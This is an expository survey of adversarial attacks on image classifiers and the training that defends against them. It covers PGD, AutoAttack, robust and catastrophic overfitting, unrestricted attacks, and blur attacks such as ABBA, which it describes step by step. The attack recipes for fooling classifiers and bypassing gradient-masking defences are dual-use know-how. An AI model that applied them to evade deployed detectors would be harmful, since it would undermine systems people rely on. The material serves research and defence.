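# Adversarial training and unrestricted perturbations: blur, pixel changes and other attacks that keep an image's meaning

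## Adversarial examples and what an attacker may change

Adversarial training is a method for making machine learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm repeatedly alters the inputs so that the model fails on them, and the model then learns from the altered versions. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as "cat" or "truck".

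An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make a model err, though a person would still label it correctly. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, show a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after noise too faint to see is added. Researchers have studied faint noise most, but a person would also still recognize a pig if the photograph were blurred or made slightly greener, or if the picture were newly generated. How well adversarial training protects a classifier depends on which of these methods an attacker may use.

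### From pixel values to a wrong label

Researchers usually test on two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*) has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. ImageNet has larger photographs and, in its standard version, 1,000 classes.

A classifier receives a CIFAR-10 image as 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1, which give the red, green and blue values of its 1,024 pixels. For each class, the simplest classifier multiplies every number by a weight and adds up the results. Krishna (2025), in *Loss Functions*, writes this as f(x) = Wx + b, where x is the image, W is a table of weights with ten rows and 3,072 columns, and b is a list of ten constants. This gives ten scores, and the highest one decides the label. A deep network stacks many such layers with simple non-linear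 steps in between, but it also takes in pixel values and outputs class scores.

A loss is a number that measures how bad a classifier's scores are, given the correct label. One of Krishna's examples adds a penalty for every wrong class that doesn't score at least one point below the correct one. A picture of a cat with scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog has a loss of 5.1 − 3.2 + 1 = 2.9. A picture of a car that scores 4.9 for car, and 1.3 and 2.0 for the other two classes, has a loss of zero.

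The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes. Each slope tells how fast the loss rises when one particular number goes up a little. Training computes the slopes for the weights and moves the weights downhill. An attack leaves the weights alone, computes the slopes for the pixel values, and moves the pixels uphill. Mądry and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y),

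where θ stands for the weights, y for the correct label, δ for the change to the image and Δ for the set of changes that the attacker may make.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first found adversarial examples for deep networks (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They chose a wrong label for an image, then looked for the smallest change that would produce it while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact answer is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This method found adversarial examples for every image they tried. They got AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, to label a series of pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065.

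The changes also transferred between networks. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues computed changes to fool a linear classifier, then gave the altered images to a network with two hidden layers. The network got 35.9% of them wrong, while random noise of the same average size caused no errors.

A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a much cheaper recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

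δ = ε · sign(gradient of the loss with respect to x).

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient for that pixel, so it needs only one gradient computation. With ε = 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional network mislabelled 87.15% of the altered images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger attack that takes many smaller steps and brings the image back into the allowed set after each one. It is now the standard search in both attacks and adversarial training.

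### Why tiny changes add up

Much of this happens because small changes add up across many values. For example, a linear score over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image might have weights that are all of size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker may change each value by at most 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. Changing one value by that much shifts the score by about 0.0003. But if the attacker changes every value by that much in the direction of its weight's sign, all the shifts raise the score, by a total of 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. In Krishna's loss, where a lead of one point counts as safe, that would use up nearly the whole lead.

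Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. With random signs, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller.

Goodfellow and colleagues give the general change in the score as ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. The effect on the score grows with n, even though no single value changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. At ε = 0.25, the digits were still readable, but the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

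It is less clear whether the same reasoning explains why deep networks fail. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, since designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along the attack direction than along random directions. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the network, while the linear account had assumed they shared one. The sum above shows how much room an input with thousands of values leaves for an attack, but it doesn't fully explain a deep network's failure.

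### Stating the threat model

A claim that a classifier is robust means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes the attacker may make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also include the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or one particular label. For instance, someone hiding malware gains only if the detector labels it harmless.

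Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker has full access to it, including its gradients. A black-box attacker can't see inside the model, but may send it queries or build examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a defence shouldn't rely on the secrecy of its design. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

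For the permitted changes, most papers use a norm, which turns the whole list of pixel changes into a single size. Norm-bounded noise is a pixel-by-pixel addition whose size stays below a limit ε. Four norms are common, and they can disagree sharply about the same pair of changes to a CIFAR-10 image:

| Norm | What it measures | Every value moved by 8/255 | One pixel turned from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
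| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | Root of the summed squares | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 3 |
| L0 | Number of values changed | 3,072 | 3 |

The two changes are practically the same size in L2, but the white pixel is about 32 times larger in L∞ and about 32 times smaller in L1. The choice of norm is therefore a substantial assumption about the attacker. *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) tests ballot-reading models against six norm-based attacks because robustness under L∞ doesn't guarantee robustness under other norms, and nobody yet knows which norm yields the most effective attack on printed paper.

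Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a specified attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one type of network that had a clean accuracy of about 99% on MNIST and a robust accuracy of 10.6% against the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.25.

Robust accuracy measures accuracy in the worst case. Any reported figure is provisional, because a better search may find errors that the original attack missed. Random trials are a poor substitute for such a search. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

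### Three kinds of threat

Norm-bounded noise is the narrowest threat discussed in the literature. A transformation attack searches over the settings of an image operation, such as the width of a blur, the angle of a rotation or the strength of a colour shift. It limits those settings but not the pixel difference, which can be very large even when the operation is mild. For example, hardly anyone will notice if a photograph shifts sideways by one pixel, but the shift greatly changes individual pixel values at every sharp edge. Because the settings have limits, a tester can still say exactly which changes the attack covers.

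An unrestricted attack in the strict sense has no such limits. Any image counts if people label it correctly and the model doesn't. Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, introduced the term for pictures that a generative model makes from scratch, with no original to compare them with. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, set out rules for a contest based on the idea. A model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and an attacker could submit any picture. The defence lost if, for example, the model confidently answered "bicycle" for a picture that all the human judges agreed plainly showed a bird.

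Many later papers use "unrestricted" more loosely. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) recolours and retextures existing photographs. *Generating Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Three Parameters* (2021) presents an attack that moves three points and limits how far they may move, so it is effectively a transformation attack. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) divides attacks into norm-bounded ones and all others.

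In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticise this imprecision and offer a formal definition, which differs from the strict sense by excluding images made from scratch and requiring that people not notice the alteration. When 346 participants rated the output of six attacks, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models (a type of image generator), none of the six passed as unmodified. An image can fail that test and still clearly show a bird. A robustness figure for "unrestricted" attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images the attack was allowed to produce.

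### Do real attackers keep to small changes?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that real attackers seldom need to make their changes undetectable. They sorted attackers by what each may submit, from changes that nobody can detect to any input at all, and looked for real cases of each. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must get past a copyright filter, but the viewers want the stream to work and will tolerate cropping or footage filmed from a television screen. Spammers create their images from scratch. A favourite example in the field is a stop sign with subtle stickers that mislead a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is easier. Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attacker who needs the changed input to be indistinguishable from the original.

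Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that ignore the limit. They targeted the best MNIST defence of the time, which used adversarial training against L∞ noise of up to 0.3 and had withstood many attacks within that limit. When they altered only the background around each digit, by as much as they liked, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also caused a misclassification, typically within about six tries, and required no knowledge of the model.

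*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is no concrete evidence that a real attacker has ever used gradients to evade network intrusion detection.

Researchers who defend the norm-bounded threat model usually concede most of this. Carlini and colleagues call it "highly limited", but they value it as a precise problem on which researchers can measure progress. They also argue that a model which fails against small noise will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker. That seems right wherever the attacker can control individual pixels, since anyone free to make large changes can also make small ones. The norm-bounded test is therefore useful for rejecting defences, but passing it is only a weak reason to trust one.

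Limiting the attacker to a small norm ball, the set of all images within distance ε of the original, is also practical because the original label still holds and nobody has to check it. Brown and colleagues needed a panel of judges for every submitted image. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), whose own attack has no norm limit, acknowledges that the strength of attacks is hard to compare fairly without one. White-box attacks within a norm ball were still the standard test in November 2026, when *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* appeared.

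Goodfellow, who co-wrote both the original 2014 paper and the critique, had meant the norm ball as a toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues judged that this had not happened, because the best defences were optimised directly for the norm-ball score and seemed to give little protection outside it. Many of these defences also made more mistakes on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who submits such images until one is misclassified.

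Goodfellow disagreed with that last point in the paper itself. He argued that errors an attacker can easily find and repeat may matter more than a slightly higher rate of ordinary errors, so the right balance depends on how often an attacker is present. The paper reproduces a calculation of this balance, in which a variant of adversarial training was the better choice only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time.

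## Training against small bounded noise on CIFAR-10

Most research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10 and L∞ noise of at most 8/255. The basic training method for this case dates from 2017, and the best accuracy under attack has since risen from about 44% to about 75%, mainly through more training images, larger networks and a better choice of when to stop training.

### The min-max objective and the training loop

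Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looked instead for weights that give a low average loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The expression in brackets is the attacker's problem. The minimum outside the brackets is the trainer's problem, which is to choose θ so that even the worst loss the attacker can cause stays low. If the worst loss for an image is close to zero, no change in Δ can make the network misclassify that image. The loss here is cross-entropy, which converts the class scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability for the correct class.

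Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. On a scale from 0 to 255, training on one batch of images goes like this:

1. Add a random number between −8 and 8 to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, move it back to that limit. Keep every value between 0 and 255 as well.
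4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken seven steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their correct labels, and move the weights downhill.

For example, a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Suppose the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient always points upward. The first step takes it to 127. The next takes it to 129, and the projection in step 3 brings it back to 128. Seven steps of 2 add up to 14, so a value can cross nearly the whole permitted range of 16 if the gradient keeps pointing the same way.

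The weight update treats the altered images as fixed, although new weights would also change which δ is worst. Danskin's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the gradient at the exact worst case still gives a downhill direction for the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't meet these conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the case for this shortcut rests on experiments. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily during training.

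Mądry and colleagues also checked how good PGD's maxima were by restarting it from 100,000 random points around the same image. The searches ended at clearly different points, but their losses were all similar. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. A ten-step attack, now the common choice, adds ten of these rounds to every weight update, though each round takes less computation than a normal training step because it can skip the gradients for the weights. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the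 total computation at nine times that of ordinary training.

The network in the 2017 experiments reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% on clean images after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack fell as the attacker searched harder, from 56.1% against the one-step fast gradient sign method to 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Network size also mattered, because a robust network has to give the same label throughout a small box around each image, which requires a more complicated boundary between classes. Some small networks that were accurate after ordinary training gave every image the same label after adversarial training.

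### Hidden gradients and AutoAttack

PGD only works if the gradient points towards a higher loss, so a defence can defeat it by making the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found this problem in seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. They broke six completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence had set for the attacker.

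Some of these defences passed the image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image looked much like the original, Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as usual when computing the class scores, but treated it as leaving the image unchanged when computing the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong, but good enough for an attack over many steps. Other defences altered the image at random, which made a single gradient unreliable, so Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random draws. A few defences ran a long optimisation on each image before classifying it, which made the gradient vanish or explode. For these, the researchers rewrote the problem in terms of other variables so that the attack could avoid the long computation.

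Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of hidden gradients, including a one-step attack that outperforms a many-step attack, and an attack that sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image. In either case, the attack is probably stuck and the reported robustness is too high.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% accuracy under the new attacks, close to the original figure. The other method, which trained partly on examples made in advance with a different network, kept 15% accuracy with a noise limit about half as large.

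Even a network with no special tricks can make PGD overestimate its robustness. Multiplying every class score by 1,000 leaves the labels unchanged, but it pushes the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a CIFAR-10 model whose scores had this effect. It kept 79.67% accuracy against a strong search that used cross-entropy, but only 40.22% when they added other attacks.

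Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

- A version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, then continues from the best point so far.
- The same search with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
- An attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.
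- Square Attack, which tries random changes and looks only at the class scores, so hidden gradients can't stop it.

The new loss divides the lead of the correct class by the distance between the highest and third-highest scores, and puts a minus sign in front. With scores of 6 for the correct class and 4 and 1 for the next two, it equals −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.4, so large scores no longer flatten the gradient. (The version aimed at particular wrong classes differs slightly, but has the same property.)

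AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 models from published papers. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. One CIFAR-10 defence fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%, while the model of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04%, only slightly below its earlier scores.

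AutoAttack became the common test because it gives comparable results without expert tuning and with a moderate amount of computation. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, scores models with it. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

An average over test images is also a poor guide to the weakest cases. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, picked training images close to a class boundary, gave them wrong labels and trained a network adversarially. They then searched for noise within 8/255 that would restore the correct label. When 1% of the training images were mislabelled, the search succeeded on 91.10% of the mislabelled images that the network had learned, while attacks on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because Jung and Szyller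 chose fragile images on purpose and the rest of the training data favoured the correct labels. Still, it shows that some groups of images can be very easy to attack even when the average is respectable.

### Early stopping, generated images and larger networks

Long adversarial training can make a classifier less robust, whereas ordinary image classifiers usually keep improving, or at least don't get worse, with long training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy throughout training. It peaked at 56.8% shortly after epoch 100 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), when the schedule first reduced the size of the weight updates. By the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%, although the network kept getting better on attacked training images.

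Rice and colleagues named this robust overfitting and also found it on other datasets and with other norms. On ImageNet, with noise of up to 4/255, robust accuracy fell from a best of 37.3% to an average of 14.5% at the end of training.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy was highest. With early stopping, the plain 2017 method matched the 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES, a later variant that balances clean and robust accuracy. The reported TRADES result also came from an early checkpoint, and robust accuracy dropped to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end. Much of the apparent progress between 2017 and 2020 therefore came from early stopping. These peak scores are slightly inflated because Rice and colleagues picked the best checkpoint on the test images. They point out that a fair choice requires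 a separate set of images.

Several other methods of reducing overfitting, such as penalising large weights, hiding part of each image and blending pairs of images, did no better than early stopping. Training on additional unlabelled images was the only method that sometimes did better, which suggested that CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were too few for this harder task.

Later work supplied the missing images with diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used a newer diffusion model that produced more realistic images than those in earlier studies. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 70.69%, 4.58 points above the previous best. The resulting models also beat earlier ones that had used extra real photographs.

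Bartoldson and colleagues then studied how to divide a given amount of computing between a larger network and more generated images. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. When the images were good, the best way to use more computing was to increase the network's size and the number of images at about the same rate. By this standard, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training set. With the same amount of computing, a network less than a third as large reached 71.59% accuracy under attack. Their best model, which used more computing and 500 million training samples, reached 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

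These gains depend heavily on scale. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18, a small standard network, on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images with a ten-step attack. The plain method gave 85.04% clean accuracy and 44.28% under AutoAttack, almost the same as the 2017 model. Adding a module that rescales the network's internal signals raised AutoAttack accuracy to 47.28%.

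### One-step training and its sudden collapse

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the repeated attack steps, so the obvious way to reduce it is to take only one step. Mądry and colleagues had tried this with the fast gradient sign method at the full noise limit, but the networks learned to resist that attack and had no resistance to PGD.

*Fast is better than free* (2020) revived one-step training by adding a random start before the step. Croce and Hein measured 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack for a model trained this way, less than a point below the original PGD-trained model. But with a poorly chosen step size or training length, accuracy under PGD suddenly dropped to 0%, even on the training images. *Fast is better than free* named this catastrophic overfitting. It differs from robust overfitting, in which accuracy declines gradually on test images while the network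 keeps improving on the training images.

In experiments reported in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse, from epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) explains why it helps. A single gradient step relies on the approximation that the loss rises in a straight line, which is more accurate over shorter distances. Starting from a random point makes the total change shorter on average. At larger noise limits, the approximation still fails and training collapses.

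Three papers from 2026 examine what happens inside the network. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained ResNet-18 with the fast gradient sign method and saw accuracy under ten-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. To see the event in more detail, Pan repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches:

| Measurement | Last checkpoint before the collapse | 100 batches later |
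|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Agreement between the one-step attack's direction and PGD's (1 = identical) | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The metrics normally tracked during training don't reveal the collapse, because clean accuracy rises and the network still resists the one-step attack. Weak tests are misleading here for the same reason as with hidden gradients. After the collapse, accuracy was still 86% under PGD with only three small steps, but ten steps defeated the network.

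Pan also looked at why training does not repair the damage. Many training programs keep a running average of the weights, which here reflected roughly the last 2,000 updates. The averaged weights kept a robustness of 44% to 46% throughout the collapse. Pan measured training loss and robustness along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Since the loss is almost flat along this line, its gradient hardly pushes the weights back.

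This suggested replacing the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD drops on a set of held-out images, which takes little extra compute. Pan combined this rule with a one-step method that also keeps the scores for clean and attacked images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the rule, but none did with it, and robust accuracy then averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack.

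The fix does not work for plain one-step training, because the running average eventually drifts there too. Pan attributes this drift to a steady push in one direction, so a flat loss can't be the whole cause, and something must also push training toward the collapsed state.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attribute the collapse to the fixed step size. A network trained on noise of only one size can learn to resist that size and little else. They attacked a collapsed network with single steps of different lengths and found that it resisted a step of 6/255 but often failed at 2/255, although the smaller step should be easier to resist. The loss had developed a bump between the original image and the point where the training attack always landed. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* had concluded that variety among the attacks is not crucial, but it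 based this on a comparison that used ten-step training, which is far less prone to collapse.

The SORA method adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss. It also gives an early warning by comparing two gradients that training already computes, one before the attack step and one after it. In one run, the agreement between these gradients began to fall around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under one-step attacks visibly separated from accuracy under many-step attacks.

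*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a network give a particular label. The one-step attack computes its noise from the correct label, so the noise can contain information about that label. A network that learns to use this information can classify attacked training images without becoming robust. In one of the paper's runs, with a noise limit of 16/255, the final network had 76.62% accuracy against the one-step attack and 0% against PGD.

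To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a term to the training loss that penalized shared patterns in the noise for images of the same class. The same network then did not collapse and finished with 33.99% accuracy under ten-step PGD. This is better evidence than a resemblance between collapsed and backdoored networks, because changing the suspected cause changed the outcome. It also fits the findings of Teymourian and colleagues, since a fixed step makes any such pattern easier to learn. Neither paper shows that the same mechanism accounts for every collapse.

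### The current record and a projected limit

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026. The best of its 98 CIFAR-10 models for L∞ noise of 8/255 was MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its network is the same type and size as that of Bartoldson and colleagues' best model. The 98 models averaged 53.44% robust accuracy. All of them date from 2024 or earlier, so the record had stood for at least a year and a half. The 2026 results of Pan and of Gonçalves and colleagues are improvements for low-compute training and small networks, but their robust accuracy is still about 25 points or more below the record.

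Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that greater scale can close the remaining gap. They fitted their training runs with a formula for the loss. For generated images as good as real ones, it is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows, but E remains however large both become. Converted into accuracy, the formula levels off near 90%. Getting to the human level, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations. That is hundreds of millions of times more than their best model needed.

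A projection this far beyond the data is uncertain, and it applies only to the network type and training method that Bartoldson and colleagues used. They note that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed. They also found a reason in the test itself why the limit might be below 100%.

Their best model misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images after AutoAttack altered them. Three people and GPT-4, a language model that can interpret images, labelled these altered images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for instance because a picture of a horse now looked like another animal.

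This undermines one of the main reasons for using a small norm ball, which is that the original label is supposed to hold for every image inside it. At 8/255 on 32-by-32-pixel images, the label did not hold for about 7% of the test set. The problem may grow as models improve, because earlier research cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that noise computed against a robust network fools people more easily than noise computed against an ordinary one.

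If people labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the projected limit. The match is suggestive, but the human figure is rough because all three people belonged to the research team and nobody checked the 7,371 images. The reported averages also imply that people mislabelled more than a tenth of the 2,629 images before the attack, so some were already hard to label.

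Invalid images may make a perfect score impossible, but they don't explain why networks do worse than people. Removing those 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

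## Blur as an attack and as training material

A limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value excludes even a slight blur. For example, a row of six grey pixels that crosses a sharp edge might have the values 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A three-pixel average, one of the mildest blurs, replaces each value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. Assuming the same values continue past both ends, the row becomes 0, 0, 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1. The two values beside the edge have each changed by 1/3, or 85/255, which is more than ten times the usual limit, though a person would barely notice the difference in a photograph.

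Norm-bounded noise can also make many changes that blur can't. Where neighbouring pixels all have the same value, blur leaves them unchanged, but noise can still shift each one by 8/255. Neither set of changes contains the other, so a network could withstand all noise within the limit and still fail on a slight blur.

The weights used in the averaging form the kernel of the blur, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the example. In a Gaussian blur, the weights fall off with distance along a bell curve, and the curve's width, σ, sets the strength of the blur. As long as the weights are positive and sum to one, no pixel can end up darker than the darkest pixel in its average or brighter than the brightest.

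### Searching for a harmful blur

The simplest blur attacks adjust only σ. In *Blurring Fools the Network*, Zhao and Li (2020) did this by gradient ascent on 250 ImageNet pictures from five classes. Their starting blur, with σ = 10 and a 9 × 9 pixel kernel, already fooled three standard networks on 97.1% to 98.1% of the pictures, which left little room for the search to raise the error rate. Such a kernel is close to a flat average over 81 pixels, since even its corner weights are 85% of the central one. With a 3 × 3 pixel kernel, two of the networks had error rates of 44.1% and 47.6%.

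Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks*, gave the attacker much more freedom. Their motion-based adversarial blur attack, ABBA, builds on a formula in which every pixel p has its own kernel:

new value at p = sum over nearby pixels q of k(p, q) · old value at q, where the weights k(p, q) sum to one.

If k(p, p) = 1 for every pixel, the image stays as it is. The attack starts from these weights and changes them to raise the loss. When Guo and colleagues optimized each pixel's kernel separately, the attack fooled the target network on 89.2% of the images. But the results looked more like noise than blur, because neighbouring pixels could have unrelated kernels.

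The full attack therefore ties the weights together so that the result resembles motion. Real motion blur arises because a camera collects light for a short time while something moves, so the photograph is a sum of slightly shifted pictures. ABBA imitates this as follows:

1. A separate network finds the main object and so divides the picture into object and background.
2. The attack gives the object one movement and the background another, each with its own direction and distance.
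3. It divides both movements into small equal steps, which yields a series of shifted copies of the picture.
4. It adds up the copies, using one set of weights for all object pixels and another for all background pixels. At most 15 copies may contribute, and the unshifted copy must have the largest weight.
5. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and the movements, adjusts both, and repeats this up to ten times or until the network makes a mistake.

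The movements may cover up to 40% of the picture's width or height, so ABBA is a transformation attack.

Guo and colleagues computed the attack on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, and tested the same blurred images on other networks. For comparison, they did the same with a fixed Gaussian blur, the fast gradient sign method, and TIDIM, a many-step noise attack designed to transfer between networks. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. Its last two columns are for the same type of network with different training.

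| Attack computed on Inception-v3 | Inception-v3 | Inception-ResNet-v2, ordinary training | Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA | 65.6% | 29.7% | 41.2% |
| Fixed Gaussian blur | 34.7% | 18.4% | 19.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 79.6% | 30.6% | 7.0% |
| TIDIM | 98.5% | 69.2% | 37.4% |

Training on noise cut the success of the fast gradient sign method by more than three quarters and that of TIDIM by almost half. It made no real difference to the fixed blur, and ABBA succeeded more often than before. Across the three noise-trained networks of this kind, ABBA succeeded on 41.2% to 48.7% of the pictures, compared with 7.0% to 15.6% for the fast gradient sign method and 37.4% to 47.1% for TIDIM. ABBA also did better than every noise attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-152, succeeding on 65.6% of the pictures compared with 44.6% to 46.8%.

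These are transfer results, so an attacker with access to the noise-trained networks could probably do better. But Guo and colleagues used an automatic quality score to judge whether the pictures looked natural, which can't establish that people would still label them correctly. They also report that stronger settings raised the success rate on Inception-v3 to 94.8% but made the damage easier to see.

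Their fixed Gaussian blur did far worse than the one Zhao and Li used, although its stated σ was larger. The networks and images differed, and five classes are a narrow sample, so 97% is probably not typical for a fixed blur.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, offer a simpler attack called Blur. It is part of the code for ImageNet-UA, their benchmark of attacks that a defence has not seen in training. The attack makes one Gaussian-blurred copy of the picture and mixes it with the sharp original:

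new value at p = (1 − m) · sharp value + m · blurred value.

The share m can differ from pixel to pixel, and PGD searches for the most harmful map of shares. The attack also smooths this map, so the strength of the blur changes gradually across the picture. Since a mixture of two averages is also an average, this is the general ABBA formula with one free number per pixel instead of a whole kernel.

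Three settings limit the search variables to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6. If these variables are the shares, the 0.3 setting with a three-pixel average would change the values beside the edge in the opening example by up to 0.1, still about three times the 8/255 limit. Blur is an extra attack in the code that does not count towards the benchmark's main score, so a high ImageNet-UA score is not direct evidence of resistance to blur.

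### Blur that a camera can produce

ABBA can assign a different weight to each shifted copy, but a camera moving at a steady speed gives each position the same weight. For a physical version, Guo and colleagues set the weights equal and made the object and background move together, so the attack could vary only the camera's path.

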